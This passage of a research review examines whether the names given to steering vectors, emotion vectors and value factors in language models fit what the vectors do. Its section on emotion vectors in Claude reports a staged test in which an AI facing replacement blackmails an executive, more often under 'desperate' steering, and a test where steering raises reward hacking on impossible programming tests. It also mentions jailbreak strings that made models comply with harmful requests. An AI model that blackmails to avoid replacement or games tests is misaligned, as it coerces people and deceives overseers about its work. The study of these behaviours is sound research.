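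In the main experiment, the largest dose was only a sixth to a half of the vectors' natural length, so weak steering might explain the small effects. Xu and Sun therefore tried vectors at twice their natural length, and did the same with vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The two tone vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5, so the specific part made up 25% to 40% of their squared length. The table gives the specificity of each pair.

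| Model | Theories, by prompt | Theories, by vector | Tones, by prompt | Tones, by vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| OLMo | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Each tone vector moved answers towards its own tone, so a steering vector can pass the test. OLMo's theory vectors also exceeded 1/12, but both lowered the utilitarian score and the answers got worse. The Kantian vector lowered the score more.

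Researchers can also steer with the specific part alone. At its natural length, it separated the theories no better than a random direction. When scaled up, it produced 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting before the answers deteriorated too much. So a direction that partly separates the theories does exist, but the usual way of building a vector mostly captures something else.

These results come from small models, and the main experiment steered at one layer. In tests at other layers, one configuration in Llama just reached the threshold, but the layers around it did not. No people rated the answers. Scores from a second grader, Claude Opus 4.6, led to the same verdicts on the configurations it scored. However, its Kantian scores correlated only 0.22 to 0.34 with the first grader's, so their scores differed considerably on which answers were Kantian.

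The models can tell the theories apart, since they did so whenever the prompt named one. But when Xu and Sun copied the activations of the last prompt token, at every layer, from a prompt that defined a theory into one that did not, the answers barely differed between theories. The model probably draws on the tokens of the instruction as it writes, and a single vector can't replace those tokens.

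Classifiers that detect ethical frameworks in a model's activations can have a similar problem. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained such classifiers for five frameworks and found that the classifiers relied partly on surface features of the benchmarks' templates. A "deontology" classifier may therefore respond in part to how deontology questions are usually worded.

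### Validity and plausibility

Two vectors can also overlap because the model itself confuses the concepts. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studied ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion but is invalid. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 32B judged validity correctly when it had to answer immediately.

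| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

The model was on average 35 percentage points more accurate when the plausibility of the conclusion pointed to the right answer, and people make the same kind of error.

For each model, the researchers built a validity vector by subtracting the average activation before the answer "invalid" from the average before "valid". They built a plausibility vector in the same way from judgments of whether single statements were true. In the two models they examined most closely, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. The validity vector was much less similar to a vector for harmlessness and to a vector for whether one term is broader than another, even though the latter used the same words as the arguments. Adding the plausibility vector could reverse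 a model's judgment of validity, and adding the validity vector could reverse its judgment of truth.

This helps explain why a model accepts a bad argument for a believable conclusion. Whatever makes the conclusion seem true also pushes the model towards "valid". Across models and prompts, the bias was about 6 percentage points larger when the similarity was 0.1 higher. The researchers subtracted the average activation during plausibility judgments from the average during validity judgments. Adding 1.5 times this difference at one layer of Qwen2.5 32B cut the bias from 35 percentage points to 7 and left accuracy about the same.

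However, some of the similarity may come from how the researchers built the vectors. They sorted the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones because they wanted to know what the model treats as valid. Given the accuracies above, roughly 70% of the arguments that Qwen2.5 32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. The "validity" vector would therefore partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented the two concepts separately.

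Similar vectors are not enough to produce the error. When models reasoned step by step, the vectors stayed about as similar, but the answers depended much less on plausibility. In Qwen3 14B, the bias fell from 21 points to 1.

### Vectors that detect a concept but don't produce it

A steering vector can detect a concept without producing it, although its name suggests that it does both. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that some directions in the outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens, separate texts with a concept from texts without it. Adding such a direction makes the concept less common in the model's writing and subtracting it makes the concept more common, so someone who had named the direction after what it detects would steer the wrong way.

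*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) found that steering with vectors for mathematical concepts had little visible effect in either direction. Gangloff built vectors for 201 concepts, such as "ring" and "metric space", and added the vector of a broad concept while a model wrote about a narrower one. He then ran the finished text through the model without steering and measured how strongly it scored on the broad concept. Steering raised this score by up to 0.21 standard deviations, but a language model comparing the texts found no more of the concept in the steered ones. Inserting a single sentence about the concept raised the score by only 0.15, yet the same language model detected it. A higher score on a vector therefore doesn't guarantee that a text has more to do with the concept the vector is named after.

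The vectors captured which concepts are closely related, but not which of two concepts includes the other, as when every tree is a graph but not every graph is a tree. Word statistics from the same texts reflected relatedness at least as well, so the vectors may contain little more about it than which words tend to occur together. The model itself represented more than that, since Gangloff could read from its activations whether an object belongs to a given structure.

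### A questionnaire that confirms itself

A vector can change the intended score and still have the wrong name if researchers used the same instrument to choose the examples and measure the result. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight tendencies based on Carl Jung's theories. Each tendency combines thinking, feeling, sensing or intuition with an introverted or extroverted attitude.

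The researchers started with more than 2,100 fictional characters, including Jay Gatsby and Aladdin. A language model wrote a self-description for each, using traits that human raters had agreed on. The model to be steered then played each character and filled in a questionnaire about the eight tendencies. For each tendency, the researchers took the ten highest and ten lowest scorers, recorded the model's activations as it answered five open-ended questions in character, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They then steered the model without assigning it a role and gave it the same questionnaire.

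One statement that counts towards "extroverted feeling" is about making sure everyone in a group feels included. Others, such as becoming "coldly critical" under stress, count against it. These statements might equally well measure warmth. If so, the high and low scorers would differ in warmth, the vector would represent warmth, and the steered model would answer the statements more warmly. The score would rise as the researchers predicted whether the trait was named "extroverted feeling" or "warmth".

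The vector came from open-ended answers, so its effect on the questionnaire was not guaranteed. Zai and colleagues also shuffled the statements and did not tell the models what the test measured, which made the models less likely to act out Jung's theory. But neither precaution helps to decide between "extroverted feeling" and "warmth".

The scores also moved mostly in one direction. Before steering they were already between 64 and 90 out of 100, and no vector raised one by more than 10.8 points, while some lowered theirs by more than 40. Falling scores are harder to interpret because of how the questionnaire works. If P is the average answer, from 1 to 5, to statements that count towards a tendency and N the average for those that count against it, the score is

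100(w − 1)/4, where w = 0.7P + 0.3(6 − N)

A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to everything would score 50. One that strongly disagreed with everything, including statements that contradict each other, would score 30. Of the 24 lowest scores under steering (eight tendencies in three models), 19 were above 50 and none was below 30. The researchers discarded settings in which the model often failed to complete the questionnaire, but that would not exclude a model that had become indifferent or negative about everything. They could check for this by reporting separate results for statements where agreement raises the score and statements where it lowers the score.

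They could also apply the competing-target test, for instance by checking whether the vector for extroverted feeling changes that score more than the vector for introverted feeling. When the researchers projected the vectors onto two dimensions, these two lay close together in all three models, as did the two vectors for thinking. They note that this agrees with Jung's grouping of the tendencies, but it could also mean that the statements for each pair are about similar things.

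Zai and colleagues do not present their results as evidence for Jung's theory, which they call controversial. They acknowledge that they have only the model's self-reports and no human ratings of its behaviour. Their findings support the claim that the vectors change answers to this questionnaire, but not yet the claim that a person talking to the steered model would notice more intuition or less feeling.

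### A thousand concepts tested on ordinary text

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as "admitting error" and "hiding error". For each pair, two language models wrote 2,000 short stories in five languages and ten genres. Each story had a counterpart with the same characters and situation but the opposite behaviour, so fewer unwanted differences could enter the vector.

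The researchers name the vector after the pair rather than a single word, which is more accurate because the opposite partly determines the direction. They point out that a vector for calm built against the average of many mostly negative emotions would largely represent pleasant against unpleasant, while one built against anxiety is closer to what the name suggests.

They then looked for the concepts in 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages, none of them written for this purpose. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 texts with the strongest readings and asked another language model whether the marked words expressed the concept. All 1,036 vectors had at least one confirmed example in each of three model families, and about nine in ten had at least 64 in a single source. This is better evidence than the Jungian questionnaire provides, because the texts were not used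 to build the vectors and could have failed to match the names.

The test still covers only the strongest examples, as the usual scores for SAE labels do. The judge confirmed only about half of these, so a high reading on one of these vectors is a reason to read the text and check whether the concept is there. The judge also checked only for the concept in the vector's name. Rating the same passages for related concepts would have shown whether "warmth" fits them better than "empathy" does.

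The vectors for those two concepts, each with its opposite, had a cosine similarity of 0.94 in Qwen3 8B. By Xu and Sun's formula, the difference between them accounts for about 3% of the squared length, even less than for Kant and the utilitarians. Scherbakov and colleagues showed that such neighbours are distinct directions rather than two noisy estimates of the same one, but this does not show that they detect or produce different things.

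The 1,036 vectors varied along far fewer dimensions than their names suggest. The researchers estimated about ten effective dimensions, although it took 46 to account for 90% of the variation. The largest dimension separated good from bad, with trust and collaboration at one end and exploitation and sabotage at the other. This may be visible in some of the steered answers. When asked whether homework helps children, Qwen described homework as valuable with the "love" vector and harmful with the "hate" vector. "Approval" and "disapproval" would describe these answers at least as well as "love" and "hate".

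Word frequencies alone were also usually enough to tell the two sides of a pair apart almost perfectly. "Sorry", for example, appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. To check whether the vectors depended on such words, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten pairs and rebuilt the vectors. Eight stayed very similar to the originals (cosines of 0.94 to 0.98). The vector for "utilitarian push" changed most (cosine of 0.78), so its direction depended more on particular words.

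The overlap between vectors matters when researchers use the vectors' names to explain behaviour. Scherbakov and colleagues added strings of apparently meaningless characters to harmful requests, which made the models more likely to comply, and looked for the vectors whose readings changed most. In Llama 3.1 8B, one reading moved from "resisting mass harm to humanity" towards "assisting in human extinction". Two others moved just as far, from "inclusive design" towards "exclusive design" and from "guilt" towards "innocence". Few people would conclude that the strings had activated a concept of exclusive design, and a broad direction that many of the vectors share would explain all three changes.

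Steering against five of the most affected directions made Qwen and Llama comply much less often, and random directions had a smaller effect. This shows that the directions influence compliance, but not that their names explain why. A vector with a similar direction but an unrelated name would be a stricter comparison than a random one. The researchers warn that a high reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction, and they recommend using the vectors to form hypotheses.

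## Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic has built similar vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed one for each of 171 emotion words. Adding the "desperate" vector in a staged test increased the share of runs in which Claude blackmailed someone from 22% to 72%.

The researchers first chose emotion words, which became the names of the vectors, then named the main axes along which the vectors differ, and finally called the whole phenomenon "functional emotions". A reader could accept the names of the vectors and still doubt that "functional emotions" is the right term.

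### From 171 words to 171 vectors

For each emotion word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

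If mₑ is the average activation for emotion e, and m̄ is the average across all 171 emotions, the first version of the vector is

vₑ = mₑ − m̄

Subtracting m̄ removes what all the stories have in common, such as being fiction. Shared content of this kind made up most of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. The researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions that together accounted for half the variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

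Most of the 171 words on the list name unpleasant emotions. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups, only 46 of the words fell into the four groups with clearly pleasant names. Subtracting the average vector therefore also shifts every vector somewhat towards "pleasant", as Scherbakov and colleagues warned.

### Checks on new text

The researchers next tested the vectors on text that Claude had not written for them. In one test, 12 messages from users implied an emotion without naming it. One user's dog of fourteen years had died that morning, and another user had just received an eviction notice. Each vector generally responded most to the messages meant to imply its emotion. The "loving" vector rose for all 12, perhaps because the researchers measured it just before Claude's reply, when Claude was about to be sympathetic.

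In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more, and only the dose varies. The "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. Both messages have the same cheerful wording, so the vector was not just responding to emotional vocabulary. But nobody in the conversation is terrified, and "danger" would describe this result at least as well.

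The researchers changed one name after looking at the evidence. They created dialogues in which a speaker privately feels one emotion and displays another, and computed vectors for the private emotion. On other text, the anger vector fired when people said things like "I am not angry". When the researchers steered with the fear vector, a character whose creditor had threatened to kill him replied, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." They therefore called these "emotion deflection" vectors, though "hidden anger" would have been a natural name for the anger vector.

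The researchers were similarly careful with a classifier trained to recognize a speaker's emotion whether or not the speaker showed it. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by guessing. From that accuracy alone, they could easily have announced a detector of hidden feelings. They did not claim to have found a lasting emotional state, because the ordinary documents that activated the classifier most had little emotional content.

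### Preferences

To measure preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, where a higher score means Claude chose the activity more often. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The scores correlated at 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector.

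The researchers then steered Claude as it read the descriptions of half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously tied with another would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

A vector for "joyful" or "delighted" would probably have had a similar effect to the one for "blissful". For each emotion, the researchers calculated the correlation between its vector's activation and Claude's preferences. Those correlations themselves correlated 0.76 with Claude's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The researchers concluded that pleasantness, which psychologists call valence, largely explains the link between the vectors and Claude's preferences.

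The steering was also strong enough to change how Claude interpreted the text. The preference test used a strength of 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. In a separate test at 0.3, Claude called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from activities that Claude no longer recognized.

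Pleasantness may also explain the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering towards the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from any of them made it harsher, even though the three words have different meanings.

### Blackmail and reward hacking

The blackmail results are harder to explain this way. In the test, Claude plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test. The table compares their results with what we would expect if only the pleasantness of the emotion mattered. The percentages are for steering at a strength of 0.05.

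| Steering | Blackmail | Expected from pleasantness alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | More |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | More |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | Less |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | Less |
| Towards "happy" | Less | Less |
| Towards "sad" | Less | More |
| Away from "nervous" | More | Less |

The results for "sad" and "nervous" contradict the simple explanation. Adding arousal, the intensity of an emotion, helps explain the result for "sad", since sadness is unpleasant but not intense. It doesn't help explain the result for "nervous", which is both unpleasant and fairly intense. With less of the "nervous" vector, Claude expressed fewer moral reservations and blackmailed more. At least some of these vectors therefore have effects that the two general axes don't predict.

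Reward hacking means passing a test without doing the task. The researchers gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% when they steered Claude away from "desperate" to about 70% when they steered it towards "desperate". With the same change in steering for "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

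The label "desperate" predicts Claude's cheating better than it predicts Claude's tone. In one transcript with the "desperate" vector added, Claude cheated without any visible sign of emotion. When the researchers steered away from "calm" on the same task, Claude wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before cheating. "Under pressure to succeed" would describe the first transcript at least as well as "desperate". The list also includes "trapped", "stuck" and "panicked". Researchers could apply the competing-target test that Xu and Sun used for ethical theories to see whether the "desperate" vector has a larger effect than the vectors for these similar words.

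These steering results are better evidence than the vector's activation during the test. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose sharply when Claude read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair secret, but the desperation in that email is Kyle's. The researchers found that Claude uses the same vectors for itself, for users and for fictional characters, so we can't tell from a high activation whose emotion it concerns.

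### The axes named valence and arousal

Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the emotion vectors differ most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. Across the 45 words with human ratings, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with pleasantness and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with intensity, so the researchers associated them with valence and arousal. Names based on these ratings are better supported than names based on a factor's strongest items, though in some layers arousal was spread over the second and third components.

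Claude named the ten groups of vectors, and some of its names do not describe every word in the group. "Fear and Overwhelm" contains 41 words, including "amazed", "awestruck" and "alert". "Competitive Pride" includes "greedy" and "vengeful", and "Despair and Shame" includes "nostalgic" and "infatuated". Someone told only that a text activated the "Fear and Overwhelm" group would be unlikely to guess that the text was about amazement.

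In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (June 2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues looked for the same axes in two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote its own set of stories, nine per emotion, and the researchers tested both models on both sets. The table gives the highest correlation they found in any layer.

| Model tested | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
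|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appeared in every combination of writing model and reading model. Arousal depended much more on which model wrote the stories than on which model read them. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories varied more in intensity than Apertus's. If so, a team that had used only the Apertus stories might have concluded that these models barely represent arousal, when the weak result came from the stories.

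The valence figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of 31 or 40 layers. They also don't show how quickly the first component's meaning can change between layers. With the Apertus stories, its correlation with valence in Gemma fell almost to zero within a few layers of the peak, although the vectors' positions relative to each other stayed much the same. The label "valence" therefore applies to the first component at particular layers, and researchers need to check it again at others.

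*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a larger replication using the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was never trained as an assistant. Claude wrote another 205,200 stories for Gemma to process. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Arousal reached 0.67, slightly above the original figure, but only with all 171 words and in late layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. As with personality adjectives, which dimensions appear can depend on how many words the researcher includes.

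Hollowell built vectors from the token embeddings alone, before the model takes any context into account, and still found a valence correlation of 0.48, so part of the axis comes from the words in the stories. The axis also exists in a model with no assistant character, so finding it in Claude is not in itself evidence about how Claude feels.

"Valence" also means more than a ranking of words. In philosophy and psychology, a valenced state feels good or bad and typically motivates someone to continue or stop an activity. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that the Claude study steered with individual emotions but never with the valence axis itself, so it offers little evidence that the axis motivates Claude in this way. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes the more direct method of steering open models with a general valence vector and comparing it with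 random directions.

Williams describes another candidate for such an axis, which Han and colleagues found by training a small Qwen model to move through a maze where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The direction that separated the two outcomes also tracked success on unrelated problems, and steering towards the penalty end made the model backtrack and refuse more often. The researchers called this direction a "functional welfare axis", but its cosine similarity to the valence axis was only 0.12. Both names suggest a measure of how well things are going for the model, so readers could easily mistake two largely different directions for one.

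Steering along such axes can also change behaviour by changing which words a model is likely to write. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which arousal vectors changed how often models refused requests. Sun and colleagues suggested that words typical of refusals are unpleasant and low in arousal, so steering changes how likely the model is to write them. This could explain a refusal, which may depend on a few opening words, more easily than a carefully worded blackmail email.

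### Emotion or plain sentiment

If emotion vectors mostly measure pleasantness, they may add little to sentiment, which is whether a text is positive or negative. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (November 2026), using eight emotion vectors in two small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier given only a tweet's scores on the eight vectors identified its sentiment 89% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one. Together, the vectors accounted for between 41% and 67% of the squared length of a direction built from sentiment alone, compared with about 1% or less for random directions.

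The researchers then tested whether the emotion scores add information beyond the model's own prediction, measured by how much more likely it was to answer "positive" than "negative". They trained classifiers on film reviews or tweets, with and without the emotion scores, and tested them on 20,000 Amazon reviews. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the emotion scores added.

| Training data | Smaller model | Larger model |
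|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +1.58 | +0.04 |
| Tweets | +0.52 | −0.30 |

The emotion scores helped the smaller model a little and the larger one hardly at all. They were more useful when the classifiers were trained and tested on tweets, adding 6.3 and 1.6 points. When the researchers matched the size of the change, removing the emotion directions from the models' activations reduced accuracy on tweets slightly more than removing random directions did, by 2.4 and 1.1 points. On film reviews, the difference was not reliable. Khan and colleagues concluded that they had not established a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

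These results fit the preference experiment, where pleasantness explained most of what the vectors did. They are less informative about blackmail, because sorting reviews into positive and negative only requires a pleasant-unpleasant axis, so more specific emotions had little opportunity to help. A fairer test of "desperate" would use a task where two unpleasant emotions should lead to different behaviour.

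### The term "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on humans under the influence of an emotion and that work through internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that having functional emotions does not imply subjective experience. They also note that, unlike humans, Claude has no body, represents other characters' emotions in the same way as its own, and has emotion vectors that mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no such lasting state in Claude. They add that Claude may not need one because it can look back at earlier parts of a conversation.

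The definition covers a model that is only playing a character, but the word "emotions" suggests more. According to Williams, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who co-authored the study, later said at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical that his team keeps finding states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". A listener would probably take this to mean that Claude is sometimes in a state like fear. The study more directly shows that Claude represents the concept of fear, including when it reads about someone else's fear, and that adding this representation changes its behaviour.

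The emotion psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even the label "functional" is too strong. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that emotions have two main functions, which are to interpret a situation and to reorganize how a person responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares someone to act. They find partial evidence for the first function in Claude but not for the second, and would rather call the vectors semantic representations of emotion concepts. They don't require a body or consciousness for an emotion, and they accept that a group of people can have a collective emotion.

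Goldenberg and Gross argue that human brains show no consistent pattern for each emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. But averaging activations over 1,200 stories produces one vector per word however much the activations vary, so we can't infer from the vectors whether Claude represents fear uniformly. Their argument about reorganization is stronger, because the study mainly measured what Claude wrote and chose. However, they also say that Claude's attention does not narrow, which the study did not test. Researchers could check whether steering changes which earlier words the model attends to, since that depends on its activations.

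Williams suggests other descriptions that would fit much of the evidence. The vectors might represent what Claude prefers, what it judges to be good or bad, which emotions it attributes to someone, or the feelings of a character it is playing, much as an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) defends the term "functional emotions" but maintains that an emotion is not "a word, a label or a single vector". On that view, Claude could have some emotional organization even if none of the 171 vectors is an emotion.

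Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the difference between representing emotions and having them may not matter for understanding what a model does. There is a good case for this, since someone who knew only the names "desperate" and "calm" could have predicted which would increase blackmail. "Angry" also had a recognizably human effect. A little of it increased blackmail, but with a lot, Claude exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. If the researchers had numbered the vectors or coined new words for them, nobody could have made these predictions from the names.

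Emotion words are a poorer guide to how Claude describes itself. When the researchers steered with the "happy" vector and asked how it felt, Claude said it was "quite content", but with the "angry" vector it said it was functioning properly and ready to help. Claude's training as an assistant made the "gloomy" and "brooding" vectors more active and the "playful" and "enthusiastic" ones less so. The researchers think this change may reflect a more measured style, although the vectors' names could suggest that training had made Claude unhappy. In one example, a user calls Claude basically perfect. Before this training, the model thanks the user, and afterwards it says the praise isn't accurate and makes it "a bit uncomfortable".

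Researchers could test the reply. Before steering with a new set of vectors, they could ask one group of people to predict the effects from the emotion words and another to predict them from plainer descriptions, such as "running out of options" for "desperate". If the first group predicted more accurately, that would justify using the emotion words to predict behaviour, but not to describe experience.

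## Value systems built from the words that models use

Two teams have applied the lexical hypothesis to language models' values by grouping and naming the value words that models use. The justification is weaker for models than for people, because models learned a human vocabulary rather than coining words to describe each other. Their value words may therefore reflect how people talk about values more than anything particular to the models.

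### ValueLex

*Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueLex, the first attempt to build a value system from the words that models use. The researchers gave more than 30 models 15 prompts that asked for their most important values. They varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are and counted each combination of model and settings as a separate respondent, for a total of 525. The answers contained 43,884 words but only 197 distinct value terms. The researchers grouped these terms by how often they appeared in the same answers and by similarity of meaning, then had GPT-4 name the groups.

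The analysis by Biedma and colleagues produced three main dimensions: Competence (with words such as "accuracy" and "efficiency"), Character ("empathy", "patience") and Integrity ("fairness", "transparency"). They concluded that language models have a structured value system that differs from the human one.

The researchers used GPT-4 to name the groups to avoid subjective bias, but this only replaces their own associations with GPT-4's. GPT-4 also helped pick out the value words and later scored the models, including itself, on how they completed 50 unfinished sentences. The study found that larger models put more emphasis on "Self-Competence", a part of Competence that includes "accuracy", "completeness" and "knowledge". That name could make larger models sound ambitious. "Thoroughness" would also fit these words and would suggest only that larger models try to give full and correct answers.

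*Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) describes an attempt to group 2,818 trait adjectives by meaning. The groups mostly reflected basic features of the words, such as negativity, rather than the psychological concepts the researchers expected.

Biedma and colleagues also tested models that had not yet been trained as assistants. These models produced about a quarter as many words in total but used 564 distinct terms, including "family" and "happiness". The groups formed from these terms resembled the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The researchers inferred that assistant training changes a model's underlying values. It may instead teach models a stock answer to questions about their values, which would also explain why the assistant-trained models used a smaller vocabulary.

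### From model text to five factors

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticized ValueLex for assuming that values are correlated because the words for them appear together. A model may list "accuracy" next to "fairness" even if models more committed to one are not more committed to the other. The paper's own method infers values from models' answers to ordinary requests for advice and relies on other language models at almost every step.

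In the first step, a language model reads some background on human values and then breaks model answers into short statements that express a value, such as advice to take a challenging course to help one's career. Ye and colleagues used about 46,000 such statements from three collections.

A second model, Kaleido, then names the values behind each statement. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained it on values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had written for 31,000 everyday situations. Kaleido's sample output for driving at the maximum speed of the road lists "Efficiency", "Safety", "Rule-following" and "Law-abiding behavior". All four are in the final value system, and Kaleido's output included "Rule-following" before Ye and colleagues used the phrase to describe what models value.

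Ye and colleagues support this step with two figures about the training examples GPT-4 generated, not Kaleido's output. All three annotators approved 91% of the generated values, and crowdworkers suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time. The second figure may understate how often values were missing, because some crowdworkers may have left the suggestion box empty to save time.

The third step removed near-duplicates. The researchers had 1,183 distinct terms, including the words from ValueLex. When two terms were very similar, they kept the more frequent one, which left 123. ValueLex supplied only 4% of all mentions, so Kaleido's wording would usually have survived.

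Ye and colleagues next measured how strongly different models hold each of the 123 values. They told a language model that it was an expert in human values and had it write one question for each value. They put these questions to 693 "subjects", each a pairing of one of 33 models with one of 21 instructions. This gave about 85,000 answers, which they again broke into statements.

The scores came from ValueLlama, a model that the same team had introduced in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They had trained it on items from human questionnaires and on the same GPT-4 examples as Kaleido. For each statement and each value it considers relevant, the score is

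w = P(support) − P(oppose)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the statement supports or opposes the value. A subject's score on a value is the average over its statements.

Finally, principal component analysis of the 693 × 123 matrix of scores produced five components. The researchers dropped 31 values to obtain clearer loadings and more reliable factors. The last column of the table comes from a later test in which they used the five factors to predict model safety.

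| Factor | Number of values | Strongest values | Cronbach's α | Weight for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | Equity, Empathy, Teamwork | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | Challenge, Boldness, Adventure | 0.92 | −0.74 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Realism, Order, Responsibility | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence, Impact, Proactivity | 0.76 | −0.89 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, Evidence-based, Logic | 0.72 | 0.77 |

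### Where the correlations come from

The scoring model could itself make two values correlate across the 693 subjects, when ideally they would correlate only because models that favour one also favour the other. ValueLlama scores the same statements for every value, so advice to submit a form before the deadline might raise the scores for "Timeliness", "Punctuality", "Responsibility" and "Order" together. If ValueLlama treats these words as near-synonyms, their scores will correlate whatever the text.

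In their earlier study, Ye and colleagues write that ValueLlama learns the correlations between values and uses them to give coherent measurements, which they count as an advantage. This may help when measuring values whose structure researchers already know, but it is a problem when the aim is to discover that structure. The scoring also seems rather generous. In a sample of 512 real conversations between people and chatbots, the method found an average of 47.6 of the 123 values in each conversation. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the list is comprehensive, but it could equally mean that many of the values overlap.

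Human questionnaires have a milder form of this problem. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) explained 60% to 86% of the variance in people's response patterns from the meaning of the survey items alone. *semanticfa* (2026) gives a range of 47% to 79% for correlations between items in three samples. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) finds that wording accounts for much of a questionnaire's apparent structure, but not all of it. Each respondent judges the items separately, so the answers can depart from what the wording suggests, whereas here one model judges every subject on every value.

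As a control, researchers could randomly assign statements from unrelated sources to 693 imaginary subjects and have ValueLlama score them. If the same five factors appeared, they would describe ValueLlama's vocabulary rather than the values of the 33 models.

The instructions are another source of correlations. One of the 21 is "You are a helpful assistant", but the other 20 tell the model to hold a particular value from a scale designed for humans, such as "obeying all rules and laws" or having an exciting life. So 660 of the 693 subjects were told what to value.

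Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) developed these instructions in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* They gave six models a standard questionnaire on human values, turned the correlations between values into a two-dimensional map, and compared it with a map based on more than 53,000 people. The difference between the maps, measured as a sum of squared distances, fell from 0.42–0.92 with a plain prompt to 0.10–0.23 with the value instructions. When told to hold one value, most models also gave high scores to values that Schwartz's theory places nearby and low scores to those it places opposite.

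The instructions therefore bring a human pattern of values into the data. The data show more about how models play a person with a given value than about what the models themselves value by default. Only 33 subjects had no such instruction, far too few to analyse 123 values.

### Renaming the "Rule-Following" factor

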